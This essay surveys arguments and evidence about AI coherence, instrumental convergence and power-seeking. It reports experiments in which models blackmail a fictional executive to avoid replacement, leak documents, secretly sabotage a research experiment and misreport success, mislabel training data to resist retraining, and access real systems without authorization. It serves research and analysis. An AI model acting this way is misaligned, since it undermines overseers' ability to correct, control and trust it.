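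### The criticism and the correction

The original version of the blog post that announced the study called these results evidence that future AI failures "may look more like industrial accidents" than like the coherent pursuit of goals nobody trained for. Its example was an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry while the plant melts down.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a LessWrong post, objected mainly to the word "incoherence". In ordinary English an incoherent agent is a muddled one, and a muddled agent seems unlikely to take over the world. But the study's measure rates model B as more incoherent than model A, and few people would call B more muddled, since it is closer to the right answer and less variable. The critic imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, whose error-incoherence would be almost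 1, and asked why anyone should find that reassuring. By the same measure, a broken model that gives the same answer to everything would be perfectly coherent.

The critic also thought the study emphasized the few cases in which larger models did worse and ignored scheming. Sohl-Dickstein replied that a schemer would fit the framework easily because it consistently achieves an outcome its developers don't want, which the framework counts as bias. This is true once the schemer acts on its goal. But while it behaves well under observation, it makes no errors of the relevant kind, so the measurements wouldn't reveal it.

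Another commenter noted that random behavior can be the best strategy. A perfect rock-paper-scissors player varies its moves randomly between games, and such a measure could count that as inconsistency.

One of the study's authors replied in the comments that the name "coherence" had caused much of the confusion, and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The author said the measure is different from how many errors a model makes, and from whether the errors within a single attempt are consistent with one another. The author also agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results implied for alignment, especially for superintelligence.

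Sohl-Dickstein apologized for the blog post, which he said the team had written much more hastily than the paper, and took the blame himself. The post by Hägele and colleagues now calls the measure "error incoherence" and describes the results as "a piece of evidence" about future failures. The heading "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence" became "Scale doesn't imply errors will be more coherent". The post also now states that the method needs tasks with a well-defined right answer, which limits what it can reveal about open-ended or hidden goals. The abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference also uses "error incoherence". The correction was a little uneven, since a heading in the revised paper describes larger systems as "sometimes" more incoherent while a caption still has "often".

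Sohl-Dickstein did not retract the study's main conclusion. He argued that measured trends are a better guide to superintelligence than thought experiments, because trends in small AI systems have often continued in much larger ones. He also thought the critic's hypothetical model really would be safer. If it pursued a goal nobody had trained into it, that goal would differ between copies of the model and change over time, so the bad behavior would be less likely to have a cumulative effect.

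The measurements don't fully support the last inference. Suppose an agent works properly in 999 of 1,000 runs and carefully carries out a plan to steal money in the other. If we score each run as good or bad, its error-incoherence is 0.999, even though it carried out the theft coherently. Variation between runs doesn't show that the agent was aimless within any one of them. Also, most of the errors in the study were wrong answers and failed repairs. A model that gives the same wrong answer to a physics question 30 times has a misconception, which is different from having a goal.

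A commenter who defended the study drew a more modest conclusion from it. If training tended to produce great general ability before it determined the system's goal, we should expect failures to be competent and consistent, like those of the game-playing agent that ran right instead of fetching the coin. Scattered failures are some evidence that training doesn't work this way. The commenter called it "extremely weak evidence" about much more capable AI, which seems about right.

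Hägele and colleagues made an exception for badly specified objectives. They believed that none of their tasks had one, and worried that in such cases bias would come to dominate as models improve. The late o3 checkpoint that broke its promise about 87% of the time fits this concern. If keeping the promise counts as the right answer, its error-incoherence on that task is only 0.13, because it so reliably did what it predicted the grader would reward. The study therefore gives a reason to worry relatively more about reward hacking, as Hägele and colleagues concluded, and less about goals that training didn't reward.

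### Three meanings of coherence

Much of this dispute comes from using "coherence" to mean three things: agreement between separate attempts, persistence within a task, and the pursuit of one goal across all tasks. Error-incoherence concerns only whether attempts agree when they go wrong. Companies work hard to make their systems persist within a task. The paperclip maximizer argument depends on the third meaning, in which all of a system's behavior serves the same goal.

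AI systems have clearly become more persistent. In the same essay that criticized the single-goal assumption, Amodei observed that models' long-term coherence increases with their capability because they need it for longer tasks. He cited an estimate by METR, an organization that tests AI agents, that Claude Opus 4.5 could do about four hours of human work with 50% reliability. By December 2026 the best models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. These figures measure how long the work would take a human, not how long the model runs, but an agent still has to keep track of its goal to finish such tasks.

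Growing persistence is compatible with the "Hot Mess" results. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of making an unrecoverable mistake at each step of a 100-step task. It finishes about 37% of the time (0.99^100). If the chance of such a mistake falls to 0.1%, it finishes about 90% of the time. When each attempt is scored as success or failure, error-incoherence (the share of error due to variance) equals the success rate, so it rises from 0.37 to 0.90. The second agent is far better at staying on course, and its remaining failures look inconsistent because they are rare accidents.

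For consistency across different subjects, the main evidence comes from *Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025). They asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, covering matters as different as money, politics and the fate of AI systems, and tested whether a single scale of value could account for all the choices. In their statistical model, each outcome *x* has an average utility μₓ and some random variation σₓ, and the model prefers *x* to *y* with probability

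Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes differ by 1 in average utility and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the better one about 84% of the time.

This description fitted larger and more capable models better. Mazeika and colleagues also looked for cycles like the one in the pizza example. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the most capable models produced one in less than 1%. Those models valued gambles at close to the average utility of the possible results. When asked open-ended questions, the largest models picked the outcome with the highest measured utility more than 60% of the time.

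Language models have become more like the agents in the coherence theorems, even though their developers did not set out to remove cycles from their preferences. This is evidence for what the theorists expected and against the idea that a model's stated preferences are only noise. Some of the preferences were disturbing. In GPT-4o's preferences, for example, the value of a human life varied by country.

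But these were answers to hypothetical questions. The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always chose the first option would count as indifferent between the two, although one could equally call it inconsistent. We would also expect a stable ranking from a model that portrays one character well. Most people can say whether they would rather see a disease cured or win a car, and can answer thousands of such questions fairly consistently without organizing their lives around the answers.

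There is much less evidence that language models pursue one goal across all their tasks. An agent that spends a day repairing a program is pursuing a goal that a user gave it, while another copy of the same model may be working on a competitor's program. Neither copy normally tries to use its job for a larger project of its own. The grader's approval is the closest thing to a common goal in the experiments so far. It influenced the o3 checkpoints on many different coding tasks, and its influence grew during training. A model that wanted approval above all would have the same aim in every task but behave differently in each, because each grader rewards something different.

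## Whether any goal leads to seeking power and avoiding shutdown

Even a short-term goal can give an AI agent a reason to stay switched on. If a user wants a report by five o'clock and somebody turns the agent off at noon, the report won't get written. Instrumental convergence, the third step of the classic argument, is the claim that the same reasoning applies to nearly any goal. Philosophers and mathematicians have tried to work out how much of this claim follows from the definition of a rational agent. Since 2025, researchers have also run large tests on language models, in which some models blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being replaced.

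### From useful to catastrophic

In his official statement of the thesis, Bostrom starts from the premise that certain things, such as survival and resources, would raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of goals and situations. He concludes that these things "are likely to be pursued by a broad spectrum of situated intelligent agents". The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, calls the premise Goal Realization and the conclusion Goal Pursuit. He argues that a forecast of disaster needs a stronger claim than either, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. It holds that a wide range of agents would pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

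Thorstad wants money, which would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Hardly anyone wants to rule the world. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which seek power without destroying every competitor.

A defender of the classic argument can answer that people hold back because of their scruples, and that a machine might have none. Thorstad accepts that AI systems will probably be misaligned to some degree, but misalignment can be harmless, as it would be in an AI that valued green tea slightly too much. To support the forecast, he argues, someone has to show that AI systems will care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that it outweighs that concern, and he finds that nobody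 has.

### A small version of the power-seeking theorem

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalized part of the thesis. A simple example illustrates the result. An agent has two possible actions. One leads to shutdown, a state it can never leave. The other leads to a room with three doors, each leading to an end state where the agent can stay forever. Shutdown and the three end states each give a fixed reward per unit of time, and the agent maximizes its long-run average reward.

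The best policy accepts shutdown only if shutdown pays more than all three alternatives. Suppose we know nothing about the rewards and draw all four independently from the same continuous distribution. Ties then have probability zero, and each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so

P(shutdown is best) = 1/4 and P(avoiding shutdown is best) = 3/4.

With *n* alternatives to shutdown, the probability of avoiding it is *n*/(*n* + 1), which is about 91% for ten alternatives and 99.9% for a thousand.

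Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by the reward an agent could obtain from a state, averaged over many possible reward functions. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, shutdown is worth 0.5 on average. The room with three doors is worth 0.75, the average of the highest of three draws. By this definition, an agent that avoids shutdown is seeking power, even if it has no survival instinct.

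The theorem doesn't require random rewards. Any four different rewards, say 1, 5, 6 and 9, can be assigned to the four states in 24 different orders. Shutdown gets the 9 in six of them, and in the other 18 the agent does better by avoiding shutdown. When Turner and colleagues write that "most" reward functions favor keeping options open, they mean most such rearrangements of the rewards. They apply the result to Pac-Man, where being eaten by a ghost leads to a single final screen and staying alive leaves thousands of outcomes within reach.

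The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The agent always finds the best policy. Trained systems rarely do in complicated environments.
- There are finitely many states, and the agent can always tell which one it is in.
- Only the long run matters, so resisting shutdown costs the agent nothing.
- No state is more likely than another to have the highest reward. Developers don't choose rewards this way, and Turner and colleagues acknowledged that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.
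- Shutdown counts as one state. If we instead distinguish three kinds of shutdown, with the agent's memory saved, copied or erased, there are three shutdown states and three alternatives, and the probability of avoiding shutdown drops to 1/2.

The last assumption has the same problem as Bertrand's random chord, because the answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities. The example also includes no one the agent could harm. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at other agents' expense. Turner later regretted the research.

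Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, considered only the goals compatible with an agent's training and asked what the agent would do in a new situation where it could accept or avoid shutdown. Under some simplifying assumptions, the same fraction of those goals, *n*/(*n* + 1), leads it to avoid shutdown. This addresses the objection that trained agents don't have arbitrary goals. But it is still a count of goals, and training may strongly favor some of them.

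### Gallow's weaker version

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), accepted for the sake of argument the most doubtful premise of the thesis's defenders, that a superintelligence's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He then used decision theory to ask what such an agent, whom he called Sia, would probably do.

In a single choice between two actions, random desires are equally likely to favor either one, however the actions differ. This agrees with the fork above, where a single alternative to shutdown would give a probability of 1/2. When there are more options or later choices, Gallow found three biases.

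Sia is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. If an action leads to each outcome *W* with probability *P*(*W*), and the desirability of each outcome has a standard deviation of σ, then the action's expected value has a standard deviation of σ√(Σ *P*(*W*)²). This is σ for an action with only one possible outcome and σ/2 for one with four equally likely outcomes. An action whose expected value varies more is more likely to rank highest among the options (and also lowest). Gallow saw no reason why gaining resources would generally leave less to chance, and he thought enhancing one's own mind might well leave more.

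Sia is also more likely to keep her desires than to change them, at least in many simple decisions. Suppose she will later choose between prizes *a* and *b*, and changing her desires now would make her choose *a*. Changing her desires gives her one possible outcome, while keeping them gives her the better of two. If the values of all three outcomes are drawn independently from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two times in three.

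Finally, Sia favors choices that leave her more choices later, as the agent at the fork does. But Gallow denied that this amounts to wanting to survive. He imagined a game in which Sia can either end the game safely or play a round of Russian roulette. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Playing leaves more choices for later, so a Sia who picks a plan at the start and sticks to it will probably play.

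None of these biases makes any particular action likely. People who pick a number between one and a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but they rarely choose either. Gallow also pointed out that something useful may not be worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't trying to become one because he would rather have the time. A machine that loves calculating the digits of π might similarly prefer not to interrupt its work to take over the world. He concluded that the thesis contains "grains of truth" but is "mostly false", and that it supports Bostrom's forecast of catastrophe weakly at best.

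Other philosophers have disputed even the part that Gallow kept. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that has dropped a goal is no longer irrational for neglecting it. This seems right about what rationality requires, but it is less reassuring as a prediction of what agents will do, since an agent decides whether to accept a change while it still has the old goal.

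Gallow's argument and the theorem reach similar conclusions, despite their titles. Both imply that an agent with random goals tends to keep its options open, but neither shows that such an agent would attack humanity. Both also assume that goals are drawn at random, which is a poor description of language models. Gallow thought that an AI trained for a task would be more likely to want to perform it than to have any of the countless other possible desires, and he called for empirical work on the desires that AI systems are likely to have.

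### Blackmail and leaked documents

*Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (AI Frontiers, May 2025) argued that language models seemed to refute the worry about instrumental convergence, because it was hard to imagine one compulsively recounting paperclips. The essay warned that newer models, trained to get correct answers as well as to imitate people, might behave differently. There were already some hints of this. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a skeptical review of research on scheming, describes one test. Researchers gave models a series of mathematics problems and told them partway through to shut themselves down. The models sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even when their instructions explicitly forbade it.

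Anthropic ran a much larger test in 2025, with 16 models from several companies. Each model played Alex, an AI agent that read a fictional company's email and could send messages without approval. In the blackmail scenario, the emails revealed that an executive named Kyle was having an affair and that he planned to replace Alex that afternoon. In the espionage scenario, a supposed competitor asked Alex for confidential military blueprints. The researchers didn't tell the models to do anything harmful, but they deliberately closed off harmless ways to succeed. The emails implied, for example, that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind.

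The researchers varied two possible motives, the threat of replacement and a conflict over goals. In the goal conflict, Alex had instructions to serve American interests, but the company was turning to a global strategy. The table gives results for seven of the models, with 100 runs per figure.

| Model | Blackmail: replacement and goal conflict | Blackmail: replacement only | Leaked blueprints: goal conflict only |
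|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 0% | 76% |

When the models faced neither a threat nor a conflict, none blackmailed anyone, and the only leak came from a single run of Llama 4 Maverick. Something about the threats and conflicts therefore caused the behavior.

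The last column shows that a model can do harm for a goal without trying to preserve itself. In that condition, the emails guaranteed that Alex would not be replaced, and leaking the blueprints would not have increased its influence. Anthropic also gave Claude Opus 4 eight different goals, including pairs of opposites, and it leaked documents in pursuit of every one. This is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts, but the rate depended heavily on the goal, ranging from 84% for individual autonomy to 2% for putting ethical principles first.

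The results in the replacement-only column are harder to explain. Alex had no assigned goal in that condition, and the emails stated that the new system had exactly the same priorities. An agent that valued its survival only as a means to other goals would have had little reason to resist. GPT-4.1 didn't resist, but Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 86% of runs. Some models reasoned that they had been good for the company, so removing them must be bad for it. Others distrusted the claim about the new system, invented a rule that permitted self-preservation, or wrote that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic suspected a mixture of causes.

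The results also weaken one of Thorstad's arguments. He asked GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible, it would give everyone tumors to speed up its research. It refused for sound moral reasons, which he took as evidence that language models don't pursue goals at all costs. But in Anthropic's test GPT-4o, one of the best-behaved models, still used blackmail in 15% of runs when both motives were present. Models often acknowledged in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then did it anyway. When Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage, it still used blackmail in 37% of runs, down from 96%.

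### What training changed

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe how Anthropic dealt with this behavior in its later models. They considered whether training had accidentally rewarded something like blackmail, and concluded that the main problem was a gap in Claude 4's safety training, almost all of which consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. When the model had to act as an agent in an unfamiliar dramatic scenario, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining to expect from an AI.

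Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant resisted temptations similar to those in three tests of misconduct (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime). Its average rate of misconduct on the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on conversations in which the user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice worked just as well as the best temptation examples with about a twenty-eighth as much text, even though the assistant never had to resist a temptation itself.

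In another experiment, Anthropic trained a model on documents about its written constitution for Claude, along with fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably. The blackmail rate dropped from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. Anthropic has used these methods in every Claude model since Opus 4.5, which scored 0% on the agentic misalignment tests.

A blackmail rate near zero can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also reached one after training on scenarios like the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues say that they can't rule out harmful behavior in situations they haven't tested, and that their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to reward hack in an environment that encourages it.

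The experiments are still relevant to instrumental convergence. After the training on ethical advice, a model in the blackmail scenario still had the goal of serving American interests and faced replacement. It considered blackmail, noted that a goal doesn't justify every means, and accepted its removal as a legitimate company decision. So a goal and a threat to it were not enough to produce blackmail. The outcome also depended on the model's other values, much as Thorstad's behavior does when he walks past a bank.

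### The summer 2026 case studies

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in newer models. They invented realistic deployments, had an automated auditor run them, and kept the scenarios that produced alarming behavior. They usually ran each scenario 20 times per model, so the rates show that a behavior recurs. The rates are a poor basis for ranking companies because the researchers had tuned the scenarios against particular models.

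In one scenario, an AI agent on a research team objected to an experiment that would remove another model's ability to report on its own inner states, and the project lead overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11 of them. In one run, it made the training run normally but change nothing, reported success, and admitted this only when asked directly. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and ten other models never interfered secretly in 200 runs combined. Most of those ten sometimes blocked or altered the experiment without permission, but they told the team.

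In another, the founder of a failing company asked an agent to help hide a $35,000 payment to himself from investors. DeepSeek V4 tampered with company records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13, Claude Opus 4.8 in one and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. The tampering is a serious failure, but it has little to do with instrumental convergence, since the models were doing what their user asked. In other runs, GPT-5.5 responded to the same fraud by warning the investors from the founder's laptop after he had told it to stop. Models also coached human colleagues to disclose confidential information.

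In the most revealing case, Lynch and colleagues gave models 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether it had complied. The correct label was always "non-compliant". When Claude Opus 4.8 was told that transcripts with this label would be used to train future models not to refuse in this way, it gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time. When it was told instead that the wrong label would discourage such refusals, the rate fell to 3.3%. Models from other companies mislabeled transcripts far less often, but the transcripts all concerned surveillance or the welfare of AI systems, and Claude models may be especially inclined to defend refusals on these topics.

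Even when Lynch and colleagues let the grader decline to answer, Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 16.7% of the time. It was protecting arguably good values rather than its own existence. But Bostrom predicted this kind of step, in which a system interferes with training to preserve its values.

### How goals and harms combine

A blackmail rate doesn't show why a model chose as it did. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) broke the choice into parts for one fairly old model with public weights, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They paired each of 14 goals with each of 18 harms, which ranged from minor disruptions to 100 deaths, to make 252 dilemmas in which the model had to do the harm or lose the goal.

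They first asked the model which of two goals would be worse to lose, and which of two harms was more severe. From the answers they gave each goal an importance *G* and each harm a severity *H*. Then they tested whether a simple sum could predict the model's choices in the dilemmas:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) ≈ α + β*G* − γ*H*

Here *p* is the probability that the model chooses the harm, and the constants α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to the data. In an invented example, a dilemma has log-odds of −1, which is a probability of 27%. If a more important goal adds 2 to the log-odds, the probability rises to 73%. If a worse harm then subtracts 2, the probability returns to 27%.

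The sum explained about 56% of the variation in dilemmas that Jaipersaud and Creager had left out of the fit. Importance alone explained 23%, and severity alone 30%. Adding an interaction between the two barely helped. So this language model traded importance against severity, with no general readiness to do harm for a goal and no absolute rule against it.

They then placed 94 of the dilemmas in a simulated mailbox. When the prompt included the facts and a statement that only the harmful action would preserve the goal, the model took that action in 45% of runs. The rate fell to 25% when the relevant emails were open but the model had to infer what to do, and to 2.8% when it also had to find the emails.

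In 84% of the runs behind that last figure, the model neither did the harm nor refused to. It refused in only about 13%. When it did reach a decision, it chose the harm about one time in six. A low rate of harm may therefore mean only that a model failed to piece the situation together. A more capable agent with the same preferences would reach a decision more often, so it could also do harm more often.

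### Real incidents

The blackmail and sabotage happened in simulations. In 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The prompts described a simulated exercise without internet access, but a configuration error let the models reach the real internet.

Anthropic first described three of the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded instead that the models had shown biased reasoning, dismissing or misreading evidence that the systems were real, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish the task. The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which in later reruns stopped only when the evidence that the systems were real became unambiguous. Another model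 stopped once it realized that its target was real, but carried on in most reruns.

The models gained access they weren't supposed to have because it helped with an assigned task, which is a modest form of instrumental convergence. But Anthropic found no goals beyond the task, no coordination between copies and no attempt to hide evidence. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases of similar or worse severity. These are Anthropic's findings about its own products, and it has commissioned METR to investigate independently. In a simulated version of the worst incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%.

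### Competing explanations

People have explained this behavior in three main ways. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) attributes it to means-end reasoning. In this explanation, a system with a goal, tools and an awareness of its situation works out that it must keep running, without any survival instinct. Kutasov and colleagues emphasize imitation: the model takes the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and does what AIs do in science fiction, which fits the persona account of where a model's goals come from. A third possibility is that the design of the test scenarios causes the behavior. Anthropic had revised its prompts to make misconduct by two Claude models more likely, and it acknowledged a possible "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which a model uses the affair because the story presents it so prominently.

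The grading experiment is the best evidence for means-end reasoning because only the stated consequence of the label changed, while the transcripts and correct answers stayed the same. A model that was acting out a story about a rebellious AI, or that found the rubric confusing, would have had no obvious reason to change its answers so much. The real incidents also support means-end reasoning, since nobody was threatening to replace the models and there was no scandal to exploit. They are weaker evidence, though, because the exercise had told the models to attack something.

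The strongest evidence for imitation is that irrelevant details affect what models do. Claude Sonnet 4 was considerably more likely to sabotage a research project when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. The name doesn't affect which actions would serve the goal, but it may change which character the model plays. Claude Opus 4's willingness to blackmail someone even when its successor would have the same priorities also fits imitation better than a calculation about goals. The experiment with admirable stories is less decisive, because such stories could lower a model's blackmail rate either by changing the script it follows or by giving it better values to reason from.

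To test the third explanation, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to decide whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment before it acted. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it said it was being evaluated. This counts against the idea that the model misbehaved only because it knew it was in a test. It doesn't show how often the behavior would occur in ordinary use, and a model's stated belief may not be its actual one, as the incidents demonstrated. The mailbox results suggest that scenarios with all the facts laid out produce much higher rates than scenarios where an agent has to find them.

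Means-end reasoning and imitation can also work together. A model could learn from fiction that an AI cares about its survival, then reason competently about how to survive. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tries to avoid relying on individual scenarios by looking for logical inconsistencies in a model's decisions when its own preservation is at stake. A simpler test would keep the model's goal and vary only whether its successor shares it. A model that wants to survive for the sake of its goal should step aside for a successor that will pursue it equally well. The 2025 blackmail study didn't make this comparison. When Anthropic made the successor's priorities identical to Alex's, it also removed Alex's assigned goal, so either change could explain why GPT-4.1 stopped using blackmail.

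## Effects on alignment research

Researchers first tested language models for blackmail about two decades after Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote about paperclips. For most of that time, alignment researchers had no general-purpose AI system to study, so they chose research problems by reasoning about what such a system would be like. They usually imagined a utility maximizer.

### Turner's estimate of the cost

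In his 2024 essay, Turner wrote that deep errors in the field's founding texts, such as Bostrom's claim that reinforcement learning creates reward seekers, had "costs measured in tens of thousands of researcher-hours". He said he had misdirected thousands of his own hours into proving theorems about power-seeking, and he called himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments", having written two papers on them.

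Turner's figure is one insider's estimate and isn't based on a count. He did not list the projects he had in mind or say how he would decide which hours were wasted. He is well placed to judge his own time, but less so other people's. He was also trying to persuade readers, because he feared that activists were asking Washington for policies based on unsound arguments.

The figure is plausible, though. At 2,000 working hours a year, 20,000 to 90,000 hours is 10 to 45 years of one person's work. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* put the number of full-time technical safety researchers at about 300, who would together work 600,000 hours a year. Turner's total would be about 3% to 15% of that. It would have been a much larger share ten years earlier, when far fewer people worked in the field.

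It is harder to say which work depended on the errors. One of Turner's examples was debate, in which two AI systems argue and a judge picks the winner. He thought the proposal presupposed an AI whose goal is to win. Other researchers replied that debate also makes sense as a way to train a model with a reward that is harder to cheat, whatever the model's goals. The power-seeking theorem is correct mathematics, and Krakovna and Kramar later extended the work to trained agents. Turner's complaint is that he learned little from the theorem about the systems people were going to build.

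### MIRI's first research agenda

MIRI's work shows more clearly how an assumption can turn into a research program. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a future programmer who would "simply specify a formal criterion of what counts as success" and let an AI search for a solution. The programmer would get the first solution that met the criterion, even if it involved turning the planet into paperclips. *Another argument against utility-centric alignment paradigms* contrasts this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which people came to use by describing the program they wanted in ordinary language.

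Soares and Fallenstein made a similar assumption in MIRI's first technical agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014). They asked how to create an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, how to specify good goals formally, and how to ensure that the agent helps its programmers correct mistakes in its design. Four of their six research topics came under the first question because it offered the most problems that researchers could start on immediately.

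Soares and Fallenstein wanted a description of general intelligence as clear as Claude Shannon's description of ideal chess play. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe had argued that no machine could play chess, since no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Shannon described an ideal player that works backward through the tree of all possible moves. No computer can search the whole tree, but programmers needed the idea before they could design programs that approximate it.

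An agent whose preferences are written as a utility function can choose between actions by computing the expected utility of each, but it needs a set of possible worlds to calculate over. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed using every world that a computer program can generate. In the standard version, a program *p* that is ℓ(*p*) bits long gets a starting weight of 2^−ℓ(*p*), so a world that takes 10 bits to describe starts with 1,024 times the weight of one that takes 20. The agent then drops every program that contradicts what it observes. Marcus Hutter later added actions and a reward, and called the resulting ideal agent AIXI.

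Soares and Fallenstein found that each repair to this picture exposed another problem. Solomonoff's agent is outside the world it predicts, but a real computer is part of the world, so they needed a theory of prediction for agents that are part of their environment. AIXI's reward depends on what it observes, so its best plan may be to seize control of its own inputs. To avoid that, the agent would have to score the world itself, for example by the amount of diamond in it. But its model of the world is a program, and nothing marks which parts of the program represent carbon atoms. They called this problem ontology identification.

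Ontology identification is a problem for anyone who has to give an agent a formal goal. People who use language models don't face it in that form, because the model has learned the word "diamond" from the same language they speak. They can still ask whether the network's concepts match their own, but investigating that requires examining the network, and the agenda contains no method for doing so.

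Soares and Fallenstein warned that their plan might fail if people built generally intelligent systems before anyone understood reliable reasoning well enough to align them.

### MIRI's changes of strategy

In 2017 MIRI began a second, more practical program. Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, explained that MIRI was looking for new foundations for AI as an alternative to gradient descent, the method that adjusts a neural network's weights. Bostrom had worried about a careless programmer, but by then Soares feared that gradient descent would produce a system whose internal targets differed from the ones it was trained on. Evolution had similarly selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans use birth control. Soares did not want to improve systems built on the principles of the day because he thought they would be too opaque to align.

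The aim of MIRI's new research was "deconfusion", which Soares defined roughly as becoming able to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense by accident. MIRI hired engineers, wrote much of its code in the programming language Haskell, and kept the results private by default. Soares acknowledged that the new methods would not soon be able to do tasks such as sorting pictures of cats.

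The program lasted about four years. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that it had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He didn't know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject, or flaws in the theory. MIRI spent slightly more than $7.4 million on all its activities that year. Some staff left, and others tried to rescue parts of the work. The older theoretical research continued on a smaller scale.

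MIRI also once had an agenda for advanced machine learning systems. According to *Agent foundations*, a page on a research wiki, MIRI cancelled it when two of its researchers left. The agenda might have given MIRI more to say about the systems that were later developed.

In its next strategy update, MIRI (2024) put policy and public communication ahead of research and sought an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans. It did so mainly because alignment research, including its own, had progressed too slowly to finish in time, and because the public and politicians had taken the danger more seriously than it expected. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff and made them more pessimistic, because they now thought dangerous AI might need few further discoveries. One researcher, Lisa, disagreed in a footnote, arguing that research remained MIRI's greater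 advantage in the longer run. That June, MIRI (2024) announced that its Agent Foundations team would leave to work independently.

MIRI therefore describes a program that ran out of time and doesn't concede that the theory was wrong. Outsiders can't check this for the work begun in 2017, since most of it is unpublished. But MIRI ran out of time partly because it had chosen to look for an alternative to gradient descent. When gradient descent produced capable systems first, MIRI had little that anyone could apply to them.

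### What experimenters could reuse

In a comment on *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026), a retrospective by former OpenAI researcher Richard Ngo, an early contributor to agent foundations saw little connection between the field and "the alignment of AIs that are being developed now". The contributor, whose main result concerned programs that cooperate by proving things about each other, described the field there as an extremely enjoyable branch of mathematics and philosophy.

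The concepts lasted better than the mathematics. Soares listed corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off, among the ideas that MIRI had helped to develop. He also listed an argument about Gandhi, who doesn't want anyone killed and so would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people. An AI might resist changes to its goals for the same reason. Tests in which a model can overwrite a shutdown command measure corrigibility, and the experiment in which Claude Opus 4.8 mislabeled transcripts is close to a test of the Gandhi argument. In both cases, experimenters could answer the theorists' question by changing one fact in a prompt, without a utility function or a theorem.

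*Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a reply to Ngo's retrospective, goes further and argues that the alignment researchers' concepts have been vindicated. Its evidence includes reward hacking by recent models and the persona account of Marks and colleagues. That conclusion is too generous because, although reward hacking fits the old warnings well, the persona account explains why a language model's goals are not a random draw from all possible goals.

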